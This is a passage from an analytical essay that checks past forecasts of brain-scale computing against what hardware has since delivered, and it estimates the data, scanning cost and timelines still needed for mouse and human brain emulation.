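The last of the six premises is that researchers will have a suitable scan and a valid model by the same year as the hardware, and even a perfect hardware forecast can't establish that. The dates given in several well-known forecasts of brain-scale computing have now arrived or are close, so we can compare what forecasters expected from the hardware with what it has produced.

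### Forecasts that have come due

The forecasters predicted different things. Moravec expected cheap computers for robots with human abilities, not copies of anyone's brain. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil predicted cheap hardware, then human-level software, and also complete brain maps that engineers would re-create in "advanced neural computers". Izhikevich and IBM predicted simulations. Soon after his 2005 run, Izhikevich told an audience at Texas Christian University that he might have a real-time model the size of a human brain by 2016, according to TCU 360, a student news site. In *Archives for 2009*, Modha (2009) wrote for IBM's group that something similar might become possible in 2019.

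Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, made the most ambitious promise. According to Orbiter (2019), he told a TED conference in July 2009 that he could simulate the human brain within ten years, and that a hologram would then talk to the audience.

| Forecast | Hardware expected | Result expected | What existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions per second for $1,000 in the 2020s | Robots with human abilities | 10¹⁴ FLOPS for $1,999 in 2025 |
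| Kurzweil, 2008 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by about 2020 | Human-level software by 2029, re-created brains in the 2020s | 5 × 10¹³ FLOPS for $1,000 in 2022 |
| Izhikevich, 2005 | Just under a million processors by 2016 | Real-time simulation of human size | 1.6 million processor cores in 2012, running 1,542 times too slowly |
| IBM, 2009 | 1 exaFLOPS and 4 petabytes by 2019 | Near-real-time simulation of human size | 0.15 exaFLOPS in 2019 |
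| Markram, 2009 | | A simulated human brain by 2019 | Models of small pieces of rodent cortex |

Moravec was almost exactly right about processing but wrong about memory. An RTX 5090 reaches 10¹⁴ operations per second, and its launch price of $1,999 is worth about $1,000 in 1998 money. Moravec thought the brain's synapses hold about 100 terabytes, and he expected computers' memory to grow in proportion to their speed, because they had always had roughly a megabyte for every million instructions per second. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times too little.

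Moravec's earlier forecasts did worse. His 1978 *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* argued that electronics could close a millionfold gap between computers and brains in ten years. But his estimate of the brain's power kept rising, from 10¹² operations per second in 1974 to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, according to his 2004 retrospective.

Kurzweil assumed too high a growth rate. At the consumer GPU price that Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in 2008, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹² FLOPS. Kurzweil thought speed per dollar was doubling every year. Twelve doublings, a 4,096-fold gain, would give 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS in 2020, which matches his figure for that year. The match may be a coincidence, since he doesn't mention graphics chips. At the 33% a year that Epoch AI measured for GPUs, the gain over twelve years is only 31-fold.

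Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, counts Kurzweil's hardware prediction as fulfilled because the Fugaku supercomputer exceeds 10¹⁶ calculations per second. But Fugaku cost about $1 billion, a million times as much as the home computer Kurzweil predicted.

Izhikevich's forecast also relied on rapid growth. His run on 27 processors was 4.3 million times slower than real time, so a real-time run would have needed about 117 million of them. For a million processors to be enough, each had to become 117 times as fast by 2016, doubling in speed about every 19 months. Instead, clock speeds stopped rising. *10¹⁴* (Modha, 2012) describes an IBM run that used more than the million processors Izhikevich had planned on. It had only a seventh as many synapses as his model and was still 1,542 times slower than real time.

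IBM's 2019 date came from scaling up a simulation with 4.5% as many neurons and synapses as the human cortex. It ran at 1/83 of real time on a machine with 0.5 petaFLOPS and 144 terabytes of memory. Full size and full speed would therefore take

0.5 × 83 / 0.045 ≈ 920 petaFLOPS, and 144 / 0.045 = 3,200 terabytes

which the group rounded up. The first exaFLOPS machine on the TOP500 list, Frontier, appeared in June 2022, only three years late. The requirement may have been further off than the date. IBM's 2012 run used a machine with a Linpack speed of 16 petaFLOPS, and making it 1,542 times faster would take about 25 exaFLOPS. The two models differ, but the later one had the simpler neurons.

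### What the hardware brought

Better hardware forecasts would not have produced an emulation, because an emulation also needs the wiring of an actual person's brain. In 2005, Izhikevich simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. IBM simulated 530 billion in 2012, and the Fudan team simulated 86 billion in 2024, but none of these models had that wiring.

The builders of these simulations mostly knew they had not made working emulations. Modha joked that the cat-scale simulation did not chase the rat-scale one, and wrote that neuroscience could not yet supply a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system. After the 2012 run, he clarified that the team had not built a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain. Izhikevich's announcement of his run, quoted in the blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, described a model the size of a human brain with some brain-like rhythms,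 not a copy of anyone's brain.

Markram's case is different because he promised a result that no amount of hardware could guarantee. He had earlier been more careful, saying in Boston University's *Mind over matter* that Blue Brain "may not be completed in our lifetime". After the TED talk, he helped launch the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023. The project produced brain atlases and computing tools, but no simulated brain of the kind he had described.

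A critic in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* said Blue Brain's deeper problem was that it had no well-defined test of success. Without one, a team can always claim progress by adding neurons. A second Scientific American article noted that Modha and Markram had both projected 2019, and predicted that their simulations would at best resemble a baby's brain, or perhaps a psychotic one.

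Kurzweil also distinguished sufficient hardware from emulation. According to Rathi, he thought in 2005 that modelling every synaptic event would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, and that 10¹⁶ would be enough only to reproduce what each brain region does. His hardware date was therefore not a date for emulation, though people often read it as one.

Moravec's expectation that machine intelligence would follow cheap hardware has held up much better, although the most capable AI runs in data centres instead of on $1,000 machines. AI developers had the great advantage of being able to train their models on the internet. Schons thinks brain emulation will need a similar abundance of data, which nobody has yet.

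### Why nobody has emulated a worm

The worm *C. elegans* is the usual evidence that hardware isn't the obstacle. According to Schons, one computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times the worm's 300 or so. Yet no one has built a faithful emulation of the worm.

The 1980s figure is right only for the simplest neurons. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes at least 4,000 operations per second, so 2,000 of them need 8 million, which a chip from the end of the decade could handle. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons says a simple neuron takes one to ten million operations per second. At that rate, the worm alone would need at least 300 million. But the exact decade hardly matters, because a single RTX 5090 has enough processing power for tens of thousands of such worms.

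In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation, and thought modest computer clusters could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies. Eighteen years later, researchers still lack the data for such an emulation.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but a model also needs numbers for how strongly each synapse acts and how quickly each neuron recovers after firing. Schons estimates 100 to 10,000 of these parameters for a simple neuron, so a worm model has between 30,000 and 3 million. In model fitting, researchers adjust the parameters until the model's neurons behave like recorded ones. The best worm recordings last only a few minutes and cover half the neurons, or less than a third when the worm crawls freely. A crawling worm swings its head by almost twice its own width every second and bends into shapes that no current tracking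 program can follow.

That last difficulty is specific to worms, which weakens the argument somewhat. Schons points out that a small animal can be harder to record than a larger one, and he expects the first good emulation to be of a zebrafish larva. The argument is also weaker because few people have worked on the problem. The worm is still strong evidence that a fast computer is not enough, but we can't infer much from it about how long it will take to get the data for other species.

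Extrapolating from past progress in neural recording, as forecasters do with computers, gives a rough estimate of when whole-brain recording might be possible. In the 1980s, electrodes could record about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements per second. Optical methods now record a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. That is a 20,000-fold gain in roughly 40 years, or tenfold every 9.3 years, a little slower than GPUs have improved. Schons calculates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. If the trend continued, this would be possible for a mouse in the early 2050s and for a human in the early 2080s.

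The extrapolation is less reliable than the one for chips. Microscopes can image only a few millimetres of tissue, and electrodes damage what they pass through, so faster cameras would not be enough to record a whole human brain. An emulation might not need such recordings, though. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan was to scan a preserved brain and infer from the images how each neuron and synapse behaves. Schons thinks larger brains will probably require something like this, using molecular data as well as structure, and calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. The 2080s date would be irrelevant if the approach worked, but without it there is no obvious source of data for a human emulation.

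### How hardware could still come last

None of this shows that hardware will be ready first for a human brain, which has nearly 300 million times as many neurons as the worm. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning facilities would be the most likely obstacles to large-scale simulations if researchers pursued emulation successfully. Hardware also arrived last in 56% of the successful scenarios in the main version of Sandberg's model.

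Whether hardware would delay a working emulation depends on the level of detail and on when the science is ready. If the science were ready in the late 2040s, as Schons hopes, and hardware prices fell at the GPU rate, a $1 billion project would wait only briefly for hardware that could run an electrophysiological model, but decades for hardware that could run a metabolome model. If the science took until the 2070s or later, the hardware for an electrophysiological model would have been ready for decades.

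Model fitting could further delay the date when hardware is sufficient, because it requires running the model many times. Suppose a team had an hour of brain recordings and needed 10,000 trial runs to match them. On a machine just fast enough to run the model in real time, this would take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, and a fit with billions of neurons might need far more runs. Building an emulation may therefore require a much larger computer than running it.

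More computing can't replace missing measurements. The Allen Institute warns that even with vastly more computing, scientists would still have to fill gaps by predicting what neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

### The time and cost of everything else

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map the wiring of one mouse brain. According to Schons, it estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and that proofreading, in which people correct the errors software makes when tracing neurons, would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project would take up to 17 years.

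Three newer techniques have led Schons to a far lower estimate of about $100 million and five years. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to about 20 times its normal size, which makes the connections visible under ordinary light microscopes. Protein "barcodes" from the non-profit E11 Bio give each neuron its own colour. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

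Proofreading one rodent neuron costs about $1,000, and PATHFINDER's 80-fold reduction would bring that down to about $12. Schons calculates that a $1 billion mouse project has to get the entire cost, including imaging, down to $10 per neuron. For a human brain, the same budget works out to one cent per neuron. Costs in this field also fall too unevenly for a reliable trend line. It took nearly 40 years to get from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent small animals, and PATHFINDER could achieve almost half that improvement factor in one step.

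Schons's simple extrapolation from mouse to human multiplies the cost by 1,000, giving about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram and tens of billions for each one after that. The first costs more because it includes buying the microscopes. Scaling up the Wellcome Trust's imaging plan in the same way would require 20,000 electron microscopes running for five years.

Storing the images would be expensive too. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a complete electron-microscope map of a human brain would take up a billion terabytes after compression, and expected that much memory to cost $1 million by 2043. At November 2026 prices, that much flash memory would cost about $220 billion. A project could avoid most of this cost by tracing the neurons as the images arrive and then deleting the images, but it could not go back to look for something it had missed. The scanning date therefore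 also depends partly on hardware prices.

For the whole job, including recordings and modelling, Schons gives these estimates:

| | Cost | Date | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convincing mouse emulation | About $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
| First human emulation | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

Both estimates depend on success with a much smaller brain first. The human figure is lower than his own extrapolation for the first human scan, so it can be right only if scanning gets several times cheaper. The mouse date also looks tight. An American government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. That leaves at most a few years to produce the diagram and build the model.

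Human-level AI could shorten the schedule, but the wait would probably still be over a year, according to the memo on emulation and the AI transition. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, and preparing brain tissue takes several weeks no matter how intelligent the planner is. Because scanning destroys the brain, researchers would also want to test the whole procedure on mice before using it on a person.

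### The surplus when hardware is early

If the hardware is ready first, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers finish the scan and the model. Suppose a budget first buys the hardware for one emulation in year H, and the first emulation runs in year A. By then, the same budget buys enough hardware for

N = 10^((A − H)/D)

emulations. A wait of one decade time gives ten, and a wait of three gives a thousand.

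The table shows how many real-time human emulations $1 billion would support, depending on when the first one arrives. It starts from late 2026 prices for the RTX 5090 and DDR5 memory, and assumes a tenfold improvement every 8.17 years for processing and every 14 years for memory. For each model, the number that could run is the smaller of the two figures.

| First emulation | Spiking network, by processing | Spiking network, by memory | Electrophysiology, by processing | Electrophysiology, by memory |
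|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 7,700 | 190 | 0.8 | 150 |
| 2075 | 8.8 million | 11,000 | 880 | 9,100 |
| 2100 | 10 billion | 690,000 | 1 million | 560,000 |

Counting memory makes the surplus much smaller for spiking networks, which is one reason to doubt the surpluses of several billion in Sandberg's model, which did not include storage. All the numbers are also too high because they use peak speeds and leave out servers. Even so, if the first working emulation arrives a few decades after sufficient hardware, thousands of copies could be running almost immediately, because software is quick to copy.

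Making one emulation run faster is harder than making copies. A model with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds that runs 1,000 times faster than a brain has to finish each step in 0.1 microseconds. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so chips at opposite ends of a large data centre couldn't exchange signals within a step. Real nerve fibres delay many spikes by several steps, which relaxes the limit a little. But Schöfmann and colleagues found that even their small network slowed down when they used eight chips instead of four.

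Sandberg and Bostrom thought the amount of warning society gets would depend on which capability arrives last. If it is computing power, emulations of increasingly complex animals will appear first, and people will have time to adapt. If it is scanning resolution, image interpretation or neuron modelling, a breakthrough could let small projects with cheap computers move quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating humans, which they called a "surprise scenario". They expected less of a surprise if scanners were good enough but too slow, because progress would then depend on how much governments or companies chose to invest.

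Cost estimates like Schons's make a small surprise project unlikely, at least until scanning becomes far cheaper. Spare computers also wouldn't increase the number of people whose brains researchers had scanned. If each additional human scan costs tens of billions of dollars, running another copy of the first brain on spare hardware would be much cheaper than emulating a second person.
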